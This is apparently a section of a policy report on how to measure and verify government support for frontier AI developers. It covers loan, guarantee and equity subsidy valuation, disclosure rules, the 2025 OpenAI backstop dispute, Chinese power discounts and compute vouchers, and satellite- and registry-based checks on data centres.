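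A government can also support a company by keeping its shares and accepting a poor return. To estimate this support, the OECD compares the company's actual return with the return investors normally require, estimated from either a standard financial model or the industry average. The two tests can give different answers, but both showed below-market returns at almost all the state-invested semiconductor companies that the OECD studied.

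China's main semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund, started in 2014 with $23 billion. Its official target return was 5%, but the economist Barry Naughton reported industry claims that a separate "strategic" part of the fund had a target of 0%. Suppose a similar fund invested $2 billion in an AI developer, and private investors would have required a 12% annual return. The investment would give the developer support worth $140 million a year if the fund accepted 5%, or $240 million a year if it accepted 0%.

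This test is less reliable for AI than for established industries. Private investors also fund developers that lose billions, because they hope for large profits later. Several years of losses therefore don't show that a state shareholder has been generous. The fund's investment papers would be better evidence, since they should record the return it expected and when it planned to sell.

### Rules on what companies disclose

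All these estimates require published accounts that are detailed enough. In 2021 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, told businesses to report government assistance in the notes to their accounts. The OECD regards this requirement as effectively mandatory for American companies, because the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces the board's rules. But the commission supervises companies that sell securities to the public, so a private AI developer could follow the rule in accounts that only its investors and lenders see. The rule also doesn't cover income-tax credits, which companies report separately.

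Italy's 2017 law would be more useful to a verifier. It requires all companies that receive subsidies from Italian authorities to publish the amounts in their financial statements. These figures cover only Italian support, whereas ordinary accounts may combine grants from several governments. State A could strengthen its commitment by adopting a similar rule for all AI developers and data-centre operators, including private ones.

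Companies in China are disclosing less. Many used to list their government grants one by one, but now give a single total under "other income". A verifier can still see whether the total has changed, but can't match a particular grant to the public body that paid it. The accounts of three large state-owned aerospace groups, including the aircraft maker COMAC, disappeared from the internet in the early 2020s, and the OECD could not estimate subsidies for Chinese aerospace companies in 2024. Several large Russian manufacturers also stopped publishing accounts after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

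Missing accounts can make support appear to fall when it hasn't, just as missing state tax reports can. A verifier should compare only companies with accounts for both years, and list the others separately. A government that promised to reduce support and then let its largest developers withdraw their accounts would also give others good reason to doubt it.

### What AI developers publish

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the United States and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in China publish audited accounts because their shares trade on stock exchanges. The accounts cover each group as a whole, so they may not reveal whether a grant helped pay for a training run or a warehouse. State A's commitment avoids this problem because it counts all support for a company that has trained a frontier model. But companies need to disclose only amounts large enough to matter to investors. Alphabet, with revenue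 of hundreds of billions of dollars, could reasonably leave out a $50 million tax credit that would be important to a small developer.

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek became leading developers as private companies, without having to publish full accounts. News reports about private developers mostly cover their revenue and fundraising, and seldom give the size of a grant or the interest rate on a loan. A private company that sells bonds on a public market may have to publish a prospectus with its accounts. Some countries, including Britain, require private companies to file accounts even if they don't sell bonds, so Google's London-based AI laboratory, DeepMind, has published its own.

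A stock listing would provide much of the missing information. A prospectus normally contains several years of audited accounts and identifies the largest shareholders, and the company has to report regularly after it lists. Outsiders can also compare the price a state investor paid with the share price. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so outsiders can now study their accounts, which they can't do for DeepSeek.

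A similar difference exists among Chinese makers of chip-making equipment. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimated state and private investment in the industry but found no public figures for SiCarrier, a young company backed by Huawei. ChinaTalk expects to revise its estimates as more companies go public. Measured support might therefore rise after a company lists only because existing support has become visible.

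Even good accounts may leave a wide range of estimates for total support. Suppose the developer with the $4 billion loan also received a research grant of $30 million and the $2 billion investment from a state fund. The loan provides between $60 million and $140 million of support a year. The investment provides none if private investors would have accepted the same terms, or up to $240 million if the fund wants no return. Total support is then between $90 million and $410 million. If the government cancels the grant, the verifier knows that support has fallen by $30 million, but that could be between 7% and 33% of the total.

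The range could be narrower for a company with little debt and no state shareholders, since grants would make up more of its support. Income-tax concessions may also be worth little to a developer that has no profits to tax. But a developer that rents its computers may benefit from support that appears only in its landlord's or cloud provider's accounts, so a verifier would need those accounts too.

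### When the company giving support makes the promise

A state bank, sovereign fund, telecoms operator or cloud provider might itself promise to stop favouring domestic developers. Its ordinary accounts would rarely be enough to show whether it had kept the promise, because they report totals and the support may be a tiny part of them. Suppose a state bank with $1 trillion of loans provided the $4 billion loan at 2.5 percentage points below the market rate. The discount would cost the bank $100 million a year but lower its average lending rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

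The bank would have to list its loans to AI developers and data-centre companies separately, with their full terms. It would also need to show what it charges other borrowers with similar credit ratings, including foreign developers if it lends to any. The list should include old loans whose repayment the bank has postponed, because repeated postponements could keep a failing developer in business without any new loans. Chinese banks have tended to classify restructured loans as normal or merely worth watching, so the usual figures for bad loans might leave them out.

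Lending targets would also be relevant. In 2016 the China Development Bank agreed with China's industry ministry to provide at least 300 billion yuan for a national manufacturing plan. A bank with a similar agreement on AI would need to publish it and show that it had ended.

For a sovereign fund, the main difficulty is ownership through other funds. By 2021, Chinese governments had created more than 1,800 investment funds to support industry. Some invest through other funds, and local funds do not have to publish accounts. A fund could truthfully report that it owned no shares in a developer while one of its sub-funds owned 20%. It would therefore have to disclose its indirect holdings, the price it paid for each and the return it requires. If it promised only to stop buying shares, it could keep supporting a developer by accepting no return on the shares it already had. It would not have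 to sell those shares if it managed them as a private shareholder would.

A state telecoms operator may support developers in several ways at once, such as by investing in funds and renting out computing. China Mobile, for instance, contributed 5% of the Big Fund's first round of money. Under OECD guidelines, state companies should keep separate accounts for their commercial work and their public duties. An operator that made the promise should go further and report its computing business separately, including its prices, profits and any payments from the state. If that business earned much less than private competitors, the reason could be low prices for favoured customers, but it could also be poor management. Normal profits wouldn't rule out favouritism, since the state might be covering the cost. The OECD has found electricity companies that sell power cheaply and receive government support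 themselves.

A private cloud provider's discounts are not state support unless a public body orders or pays for them. Cloud companies often own shares in AI developers and have commercial reasons to offer them good terms. But a provider that receives state support can pass some of it on. To show that it treated domestic and foreign developers equally, it would have to publish the average price it charged each group for the same chips, separated by the size and length of the contract. If domestic developers paid $2.00 an hour for 100 million hours and foreign developers paid $2.50 an hour on similar terms, the discount would be worth $50 million. A provider that served no foreign developers would have to use competitors' prices for the comparison.

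## Finding favourable treatment that involves no payment

A developer may get its power connection early, or borrow cheaply because lenders expect the state to rescue it, without either benefit being recorded in its own accounts or the government's. To find such favours, a verifier has to compare the developer's terms with those of a similar company that gets no official help.

| Favour | Comparison that would reveal it | Evidence needed |
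|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | Interest on a similar loan without the guarantee | Loan agreements and the fee for the guarantee |
| Expected rescue | Borrowing costs of similar companies that nobody expects the state to save | Bond prices, and credit ratings with and without state help |
| Public purchasing | The price private customers pay for the same service | Contracts, rival bids and records of use |
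| Discounted electricity | The price another large user pays in the same area | Published tariffs and electricity bills |
| Vouchers or free time on public compute | Commercial rent for the same chips | Lists of recipients, rental contracts and usage logs |
| Public land | The price of similar plots at open auction | Sale or lease documents |
| Fast permits and grid connections | Waiting times for other projects of similar size | Application and approval dates |
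| Tariff exemption | The duty other importers pay on the same goods | Customs rules and import records |
| Rules that steer buyers to domestic chips or models | What buyers choose where no such rule applies | Purchasing rules, and sales before and after them |

### How a guarantee lowers the cost of borrowing

A guarantor promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. The lender takes less risk and so charges less interest. Article 14 of the WTO's subsidies agreement values a government guarantee by this saving, adjusted for any fee:

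Yearly subsidy value = loan × (rate without the guarantee − rate with it − fee)

Suppose a developer could borrow $8 billion at 9% on its own, or at 6% with a government guarantee that costs 1% a year. The guarantee saves $240 million in interest and costs $80 million in fees, so it is worth $160 million a year. If the fee were 3%, the guarantee would be worth nothing, and a verifier shouldn't count it as support.

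As with a government loan, the budget might show no cost. If officials expect a 2% chance of default each year and a loss of half the money in a default, the expected loss is $80 million, which the fee exactly covers. Private lenders would charge more, to cover the risk that many borrowers fail at once.

The formula can also understate the benefit, because lenders may lend more against the same building once they have a guarantee. Suppose the data centre costs $10 billion and lenders would have stopped at $6 billion without a guarantee. Shareholders, who might expect a 15% return, would then have had to supply $2 billion more. Replacing that $2 billion with debt that costs 7%, including the fee, saves $160 million a year, on top of the $120 million saved on the first $6 billion. The guarantee is therefore worth somewhat less than $280 million a year, since shareholders want a higher return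 from a company with more debt.

An unwritten promise of rescue works the same way, but without a contract or fee. Lenders who charge two percentage points of interest to cover their expected losses need only one if they come to believe there is an even chance that the government would repay them. The developer then saves $80 million a year on $8 billion of debt. No official has committed any money, so nothing appears in the budget unless the developer fails and the government steps in.

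Official denials may not change what lenders believe. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large American mortgage companies, told investors in writing that the US government did not guarantee their debt. Investors still lent to them at rates close to the Treasury's, and the government rescued both companies in September 2008.

### The OpenAI "backstop" dispute

In late 2025 OpenAI and the White House both denied any plan for a federal guarantee, but OpenAI had already asked for several other kinds of help. In a letter to the White House science office on 27 October, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, asked for a tax credit for chip factories to be extended to AI servers, AI data centres and parts for the electricity grid (Lehane, 2025). The credit is worth 35%, so a qualifying investment of $10 billion would earn a credit of $3.5 billion. Lehane also proposed grants, loans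 and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, partly to shorten the wait for transformers and other grid equipment. He also wanted a fast track that would let simple AI infrastructure projects "skip the line".

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, went further at a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November. She described a government guarantee that would reduce the cost of financing and, in KTVZ's fuller quotation, increase the debt a company could take on. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she replied "Exactly", according to Warren (2026). Friar soon retracted the idea. *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (AFP, 2025) quotes her LinkedIn post, in which she said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word had "muddied the point".

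The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout because the country had at least five major frontier companies and others would replace any that failed (Quartz). In the same statement he said the government wanted to make permits and power easier to get (PYMNTS), so he was still offering another kind of support. On 7 November Altman repeated the request for the wider tax credit (Business Day, 2025).

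Altman's denial and Lehane's letter conflict less than the coverage suggested. Lehane asked for loan guarantees for manufacturers, while Altman rejected guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres. OpenAI would still gain from cheaper electrical transformers. Lehane also asked for a 35% tax credit for data centres, which could be worth far more to OpenAI than a guarantee. A verifier who only asked whether OpenAI had a guarantee would miss both benefits.

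Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and the head of the science office, Michael Kratsios, on 18 November. In her letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she asked what support they planned to give AI companies, when any meetings about it took place and who took part, and whether officials had prepared plans for an "explicit or implicit backstop". She asked for a reply by 1 December. FedScoop got no comment from the White House for *Warren wants Trump White House to promise it won’t bail out OpenAI*, and OpenAI referred its reporter to Altman's post. By late January the White House had not replied to Warren, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026).

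Warren then wrote to Altman on 28 January 2026. She pointed out that he had declined guarantees for OpenAI but had not opposed them for the wider industry. She asked for details of any talks with the government about loan guarantees, a list of all the support OpenAI had requested, and how much a guarantee would save the company in debt costs. Her deadline was 13 February, and neither side appears to have published a reply.

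The White House's silence is weak evidence of a hidden plan, because an administration with no plan might also see little reason to answer a critic from the other party.

### What would show that no guarantee exists

A verifier could rule out a formal guarantee with fair confidence. Lenders will not cut their rates for a guarantee they can't enforce, so the loan agreement or bond prospectus should name the guarantor. American agencies generally need authority from Congress to guarantee loans. A verifier could list the programmes with that authority, such as the Energy Department's loan office, and check who has borrowed under each. Officials and company directors could sign statements that no side agreement exists, with penalties for lying.

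An expected rescue is much harder to rule out, because it depends on what lenders believe. Rating agencies give many banks one rating that assumes state help and another that doesn't. If companies with the higher rating borrow at 5% and those with the lower rating borrow at 6%, the expected rescue lowers the interest rate by about one percentage point. An agency could rate AI developers in the same way. A verifier could also check whether a developer's bonds fall in price when officials say there will be no rescue. If they do and those of similar companies don't, lenders had probably been counting on a rescue, although other news on the same day could have the same effect.

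Neither test would work well on OpenAI, which had little debt of its own in late 2025. Warren cites a Financial Times estimate that its partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it. A verifier would therefore have to study the bonds of partners such as Oracle and CoreWeave, but the prices of those bonds also reflect the partners' other business.

A government is also more likely to rescue a developer whose failure would bring down banks. Sacks's argument that other companies would replace a failed developer doesn't address this danger. In June 2026 Warren and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to collect data from banks, insurers and private credit funds on their exposure to AI companies, and to require a public report on the findings (Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026)). A government shareholding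 would also give officials a reason to intervene, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* argues.

A law against rescuing AI developers would be more convincing than a statement from an adviser, but a later legislature could repeal it in a crisis. Some politicians have kept the option open. Senator Ron Wyden, for example, told Quartz that he would not approve a rescue without "vigorous oversight" in place beforehand. A verifier could honestly report, at most, that it had found no formal guarantee and that the developer's borrowing costs showed no sign that lenders expected one.

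### Land, power and permits in Ohio

In August 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia, rather than a government, gave OpenAI a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a data centre in southern Ohio. OpenAI is leasing the data centre for 20 years from SB Energy, which is majority-owned by Japan's SoftBank. If OpenAI leaves, SB Energy must first look for another tenant and then try to sell the site, and Nvidia pays any shortfall below an agreed value, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*.

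Nvidia's private guarantee has two problems as a comparison for a public one. First, early reports conflicted on its terms. Nvidia said it covered part of the lease and power payments (Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026)), while the Hindustan Times' sources said it protected the value of the site and not the lease payments. Second, Nvidia expects its reward to come largely from selling chips. It will be the only chip supplier for the first half of the site, which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks could bring in up to $200 billion. A bank with no chips to sell would presumably want a substantial fee, so a government that copied Nvidia's terms without charging one would be giving support.

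The federal government is contributing land and electricity. Part of the site is the Energy Department's former uranium-enrichment plant. The campus will rely on a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant that the US government owns and Japan is financing under a trade deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was involved in deciding who would get the power while the parties were still negotiating, according to Mint's *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $250 billion financing*. So even if the government truthfully says it has not guaranteed this lease, it may still have done OpenAI a considerable favour.

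To judge the size of the favour, a verifier would need the rent, the price of the electricity and a record of whether other companies had a chance to bid. SoftBank and SB Energy plan to spend $4.2 billion on the regional grid, and a verifier should weigh that spending against any discount. Even at full price, early access to that much power could be very valuable, since a competitor may have to wait years for it.

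Waiting times are the best test for permits and grid connections. If frontier developers wait 12 months and other projects of the same size in the same region wait 30, officials may be putting the developers first. The developers may also have chosen easier sites or filed better applications, so a verifier should look for cases where officials processed a later application before an earlier one.

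Tariff exemptions are simpler to value. If importers normally pay a 10% duty on servers, an exemption saves a developer $100 million on every $1 billion of imports. If the government later abolishes the duty for everyone, the developer loses its advantage over other importers but its costs stay the same, so the government could report that it had ended the favourable treatment without slowing any training run.

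### Power discounts and compute vouchers in China

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and other provinces with many data centres were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some of the largest ones, but only if they ran on Chinese chips. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) reports that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent faced higher power costs after Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips in September. Most Chinese alternatives, from companies such as Huawei and Cambricon, use more energy for the same work, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

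The ban makes the discount harder to value. Suppose a data centre would spend 100 million yuan a year on electricity with Nvidia chips, and 140 million with Chinese chips at the normal price. With Chinese chips at half price, it pays 70 million. That is 70 million less than another local user would pay for the same electricity, but only 30 million less than the data centre's own bill before the ban. A verifier should count the 70 million, because the government could lift the ban later and keep the discount. The ban favours Chinese chipmakers at the developers' expense, so a verifier should list it as support for compute but leave it out of the total that developers have gained.

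The evidence for the discounts is thin. OODA Loop's *China offers tech giants cheap power to boost domestic AI chips* notes that the Financial Times relied on people familiar with the matter. A published tariff would be stronger evidence, and bills from the same data centre before and after the change would be better still. The Chinese government has tracked information about data centres' energy since 2020, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, so an inspector with access could request official records.

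Compute vouchers are much better documented, because cities advertise them. A voucher covers part of a company's bill for renting AI chips, so the developer may never receive any cash. In July 2025 Shanghai offered 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of vouchers that covered up to 30% of the rent (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025)). If every recipient got the 30% rate, the vouchers would support 2 billion yuan of rentals.

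The English summary of Shanghai's measures omits the most generous terms. Under the Chinese text, Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), the city and its districts can together pay up to 100% of the rent for up to a year, with preference for young and small companies. The measures also offer up to 10% of the cost of building facilities with domestic technology, 300 million yuan in vouchers for using other companies' models, and 100 million yuan for buying training data.

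Shanghai ran another round of subsidies in 2026, with compute vouchers that cover only chips rented from unaffiliated providers (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, 2026). Otherwise a company could rent chips from its own subsidiary at an inflated price and have the city pay. A separate Shanghai policy offers up to 40 million yuan to companies that rent compute for industrial AI (Yicai Global, 2026). Fujian province also subsidises purchases of computing services (Fujian Department of Industry and Information Technology, *福建省工业和信息化厅关于开展2026年省级人工智能项目申报工作的通知*, 2026).

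A verifier with access to the voucher applications could use them to separate frontier training from smaller projects. On a form from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, applicants enter the type and number of chips, the size of the model, and the start and end of each job to the second. They must also bring the original computer logs so that officials can check entries on the spot. The form's worked example is 128 chips rented for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, of which the company used 88%. A company renting 128 chips is far from the frontier, so much of this support may fall outside a commitment on frontier AI, unless a large developer collects many vouchers through different subsidiaries.

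### When a government contract is a subsidy

Governments also buy AI because they need it, and the contract alone may not show whether they are supporting the seller as well. In July 2025, a month after its agreement with OpenAI, the US Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same $200 million ceiling.

One test is whether developers really competed for the awards. Choosing four suppliers is better evidence of competition than choosing one, but all four are American, so the awards could still favour domestic developers over foreign ones. Security is a plausible reason for that choice, but a verifier checking for equal treatment would still have to record the preference. The OpenAI agreement was also for a prototype, and such agreements are exempt from most of the usual federal purchasing rules. A verifier would want to know who else applied and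 why officials rejected them.

A verifier can also check whether the government overpays. Under the WTO agreement, a government that buys goods confers a benefit only if it pays more than their market value. A chatbot subscription has a commercial price, but a prototype for the armed forces usually doesn't, so a verifier would have to estimate a fair price from its cost plus a normal profit. A low price doesn't rule out favourable treatment. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. The agencies were not overpaying, but the companies may have hoped that officials would come to depend on their products and pay much more later.

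The third test is whether the state needed what it bought, which records of use can help show. If a ministry pays for 100,000 accounts and its staff use 5,000, the purchase looks more like support. The developer gains less than it would from a grant of the same size because it has to provide the service, but unused accounts cost it almost nothing.

Research contracts are harder to classify because the same work can serve both the government and the developer. In the WTO case over American support for Boeing, a panel found that research paid for by the space agency NASA was mainly for Boeing's use rather than the government's, and was therefore a subsidy. An appeal upheld the finding of a subsidy on different reasoning. For AI, a verifier should check who owns the results and whether the developer can use them in its commercial models. Adapting a system to one military database is probably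 a purchase. If a government department pays for a better training method and the developer uses it in every later model, much of the contract is support, even if the price is fair.

### The objection that everything is favouritism

Almost any public policy helps AI developers somehow. For example, they employ graduates of public universities and rely on courts to enforce their contracts. The AI Now Institute takes a fairly broad view of support, counting faster government adoption of AI and help with exports as part of a bailout. It defines a bailout as support to prevent a company or industry from collapsing, yet in November 2025 Quartz saw no prominent AI company in imminent danger of collapse. If a verifier counted everything on such a broad list, no government could show that it had stopped supporting AI developers.

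Trade law counts only support that is specific to certain companies or industries. Under Article 2 of the WTO agreement, support normally isn't specific if the law sets neutral conditions, such as a company's size, and everyone who meets them qualifies automatically. Because officials could write neutral rules that only a few companies can use, investigators can also look at whether a small group receives most of the benefit or a disproportionate share, and at how officials have used their discretion. They have to allow for how varied the economy is and how long the programme has existed, since a new programme may not have had time to attract many users.

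By this test, public universities and a tariff cut on all imports do not count as support for AI. The Chinese power discount is specific because it depends on using domestic chips in a data centre. Shanghai's 2026 vouchers are also specific because, although companies in fields from finance to healthcare can get them, they cover only work on AI models and agents. The tax credit that Lehane wanted is harder to classify at a glance. Extending it to transformers and steel would make it look more like a general industrial policy, even though extending it to data centres could greatly increase what AI developers receive. It would probably still be specific, because most industries could not claim it.

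Faster permits can favour data centres even when the policy formally covers every large building project. If data centres make up 10% of the applications but 70% of the accelerated approvals, a verifier has good reason to treat the policy as a favour to them. The comparison requires data on all applicants, which governments publish less often than the names of the successful ones.

Specificity alone doesn't make something support. A Defense Department contract with OpenAI is specific to OpenAI, but it isn't support if the department needed the work and paid a fair price. The specificity test also excludes too much for someone worried about the speed of frontier training. If a government halved electricity prices for every industry, the benefit wouldn't be specific to AI, but AI developers could still afford much more training. A commitment could leave general policies out of the total but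 require the government to report how much of their benefit goes to frontier developers.

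## Checking chips, data centres and electricity

State support such as cheap power or a fast permit can leave no payment record, but the data centre a developer builds with it is hard to hide. Researchers have worked out many ways to find data centres, count the chips inside and check what they are doing. They designed these methods for agreements to limit AI training, where it doesn't matter who paid for the chips.

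### Finding compute without permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of ten methods. Five count as national technical means because they need no consent from the state under suspicion: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

Satellite images work best for finding large data centres. Analysts look for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a substation. A warehouse may be as big, but it has loading bays instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick. This limit is approximate because it is based on a test by Joshua Clymer, whose image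 classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. At 1 megawatt the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 0.1 megawatts the whole data centre fits inside a 12-metre container.

Wasil and colleagues thought infrared images could reveal hidden data centres, because chips give off a lot of heat. But they noted that an operator could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Some people have suggested putting the data centre itself underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, 2026) examines whether outsiders could detect one, because nobody had seriously investigated this.

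Electricity records can also point to a data centre, because data centres draw fairly steady power day and night, while most offices use much less at night. An analyst can use the total energy consumed to estimate roughly how much computing the site does. However, the verifier needs the utility's records, which a rival state might have to steal. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similarly steady demand, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

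Customs data could show that a country is importing more AI chips than its declared data centres need, but wouldn't cover chips made at home. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Financial intelligence would rely on banks to flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, but a buyer could hide behind shell companies.

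### What needs access, and what needs new hardware

Inspections could start almost at once if governments agreed to them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers may soon be able to spread one training run over many small sites. A registry could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre, which is feasible because very few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them.

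*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could set these up with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff who are good at lying. The other three use security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around these three until engineers develop them much further. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

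In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues give the clearest timetable. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal, but could verify rules about what data centres compute only after five years of serious effort. One way to verify such rules would require new monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides trust to analyse the results. Methods that need no cooperation can reveal only broad features of a state's activities, such as its investment in compute and power.

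Chips that report their own location would also need new hardware. Servers around the world would send signals to a chip and time its replies, and a quick reply would show that the chip was near that server. But if the chip's owner extracted the secret key that identifies it, another device could reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor for monitoring chips in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They expect most of the other methods they studied to need years of research.

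The newest work focuses on what verifiers might miss. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that researchers had paid most attention to monitoring known chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because better algorithms will let smaller sites do work that now needs large ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including ways to find covert projects. Such methods could help verifiers check public funding for researchers.

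A verifier of state support can do without much of the new hardware, since most of it is for checking what chips are computing. The verifier needs to know this only if the parties have agreed to measure support by the share of a data centre's work that is frontier training. Otherwise it mainly needs to know how large a site is, who owns and uses it, and who paid for it. With existing methods, it can usually determine the size and sometimes the owner and users.

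### Why these methods don't show who paid

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | A site's size, when it was built and often whether it is running | Who owns it and who paid |
| Electricity monitoring | How much power the site uses | The price of the power |
| Customs data | How many chips arrived, and the importer | Where the importer got the money |
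| Chip registry | Where each chip is and who holds it | The price and the source of the finance |
| Data-centre inspection | The number of chips and perhaps their work | The loans and tax breaks behind them |
| Financial intelligence | Who paid the chip seller | Guarantees, and whether a loan was cheap |
| Whistleblowers | Anything an insider knows | Whether the insider is right, and what other agencies are doing |

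A data centre built with an interest-free loan from a state bank would look the same, use the same amount of power and hold the same number of chips if it had been built with private loans. Support can also increase without any new construction. Shanghai's vouchers help companies rent chips that are already running, so a chip registry would show no change when the city started or stopped paying.

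Financial intelligence and whistleblowers come closest to showing who paid, although Wasil and colleagues proposed them for detecting secret AI development. An analyst could look for transfers from a state bank to a company buying chips. In the early 2010s, an American bank's report of suspicious activity led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of over $100 million. But a legal subsidy wouldn't look suspicious to a bank, and a government hiding a subsidy would be unlikely to share its banks' reports with a rival.

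An official at a state bank could reveal the terms of a secret loan, which no satellite can detect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to, and three people shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. An agreement to cut state support might not provide for fines, in which case its members would have to fund the rewards themselves. They would also need to protect the official, who might be breaking secrecy laws at home.

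Public documents show ownership better than images do. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, reports that a subsidiary of state-owned China Telecom operates at least four data centres in Xinjiang, in western China. From above, these sites might look no different from a private company's. C4ADS also studied regional government documents that mention the technology in data-centre projects.

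### What trackers could measure in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a database of large AI data centres. At the end of November, the database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power available to the computers. The sites could draw 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December, but the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

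Most of the sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. The database also covers sites in Malaysia and China. In September, only three of its 86 sites were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, an interactive chart based on Epoch AI's data. Globaia attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to a lack of Chinese data centres.

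A tracker's total can rise because its researchers have found older data centres, so the 13 sites that Epoch AI added between September and the end of November may not all be new. A verifier should therefore compare the same sites from one year to the next.

To estimate a site's power, Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and measure their fans. From this they calculate how much heat the equipment can remove, and therefore how much power the computers can use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they estimated that seven cooling towers provided 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Where they had another figure to compare, such as a known number of chips, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. But they had adjusted their model using those same figures, so this wasn't an independent test. A further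 analysis suggested that 80% of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work on them.

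Lists of the largest data centres can also change within weeks and conflict with each other. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, at 946 megawatts, but by the end of the month the database had it at 1,246. The site may have added equipment, or the researchers may have revised their estimate. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach 1 gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, ranked it fourth.

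Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database's entry on a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a data centre in China. It dates the start of land clearing to October 2023. The researchers judged that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because coloured blurs in a satellite image suggested that its cooling fans were turning. Later they saw what appeared to be water vapour above the cooling towers. For another building, they used a local government announcement that it had passed a completion check. They estimate that the site has 170 megawatts of IT power and cost $6.4 billion, but this evidence can't show how much of the money came from Huawei and how much, if any, came from the state.

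Sometimes it is unclear who receives the support. A second site in Inner Mongolia belongs to the data-centre company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the site's power at 221 megawatts and its cost at $8.4 billion, but describes the chips only as "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A verifier that found the site had cheap state power still couldn't confidently say which AI developer had benefited.

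### Closures, pauses and permits

Physical evidence is most useful when a government claims to have closed or stopped expanding a facility it owns. If State A promised not to enlarge a public supercomputing centre, satellite images taken every few months would show whether builders were clearing land or adding cooling towers. The operator could still replace old chips with faster ones inside the same building, so a site that has stopped growing may still be receiving state support.

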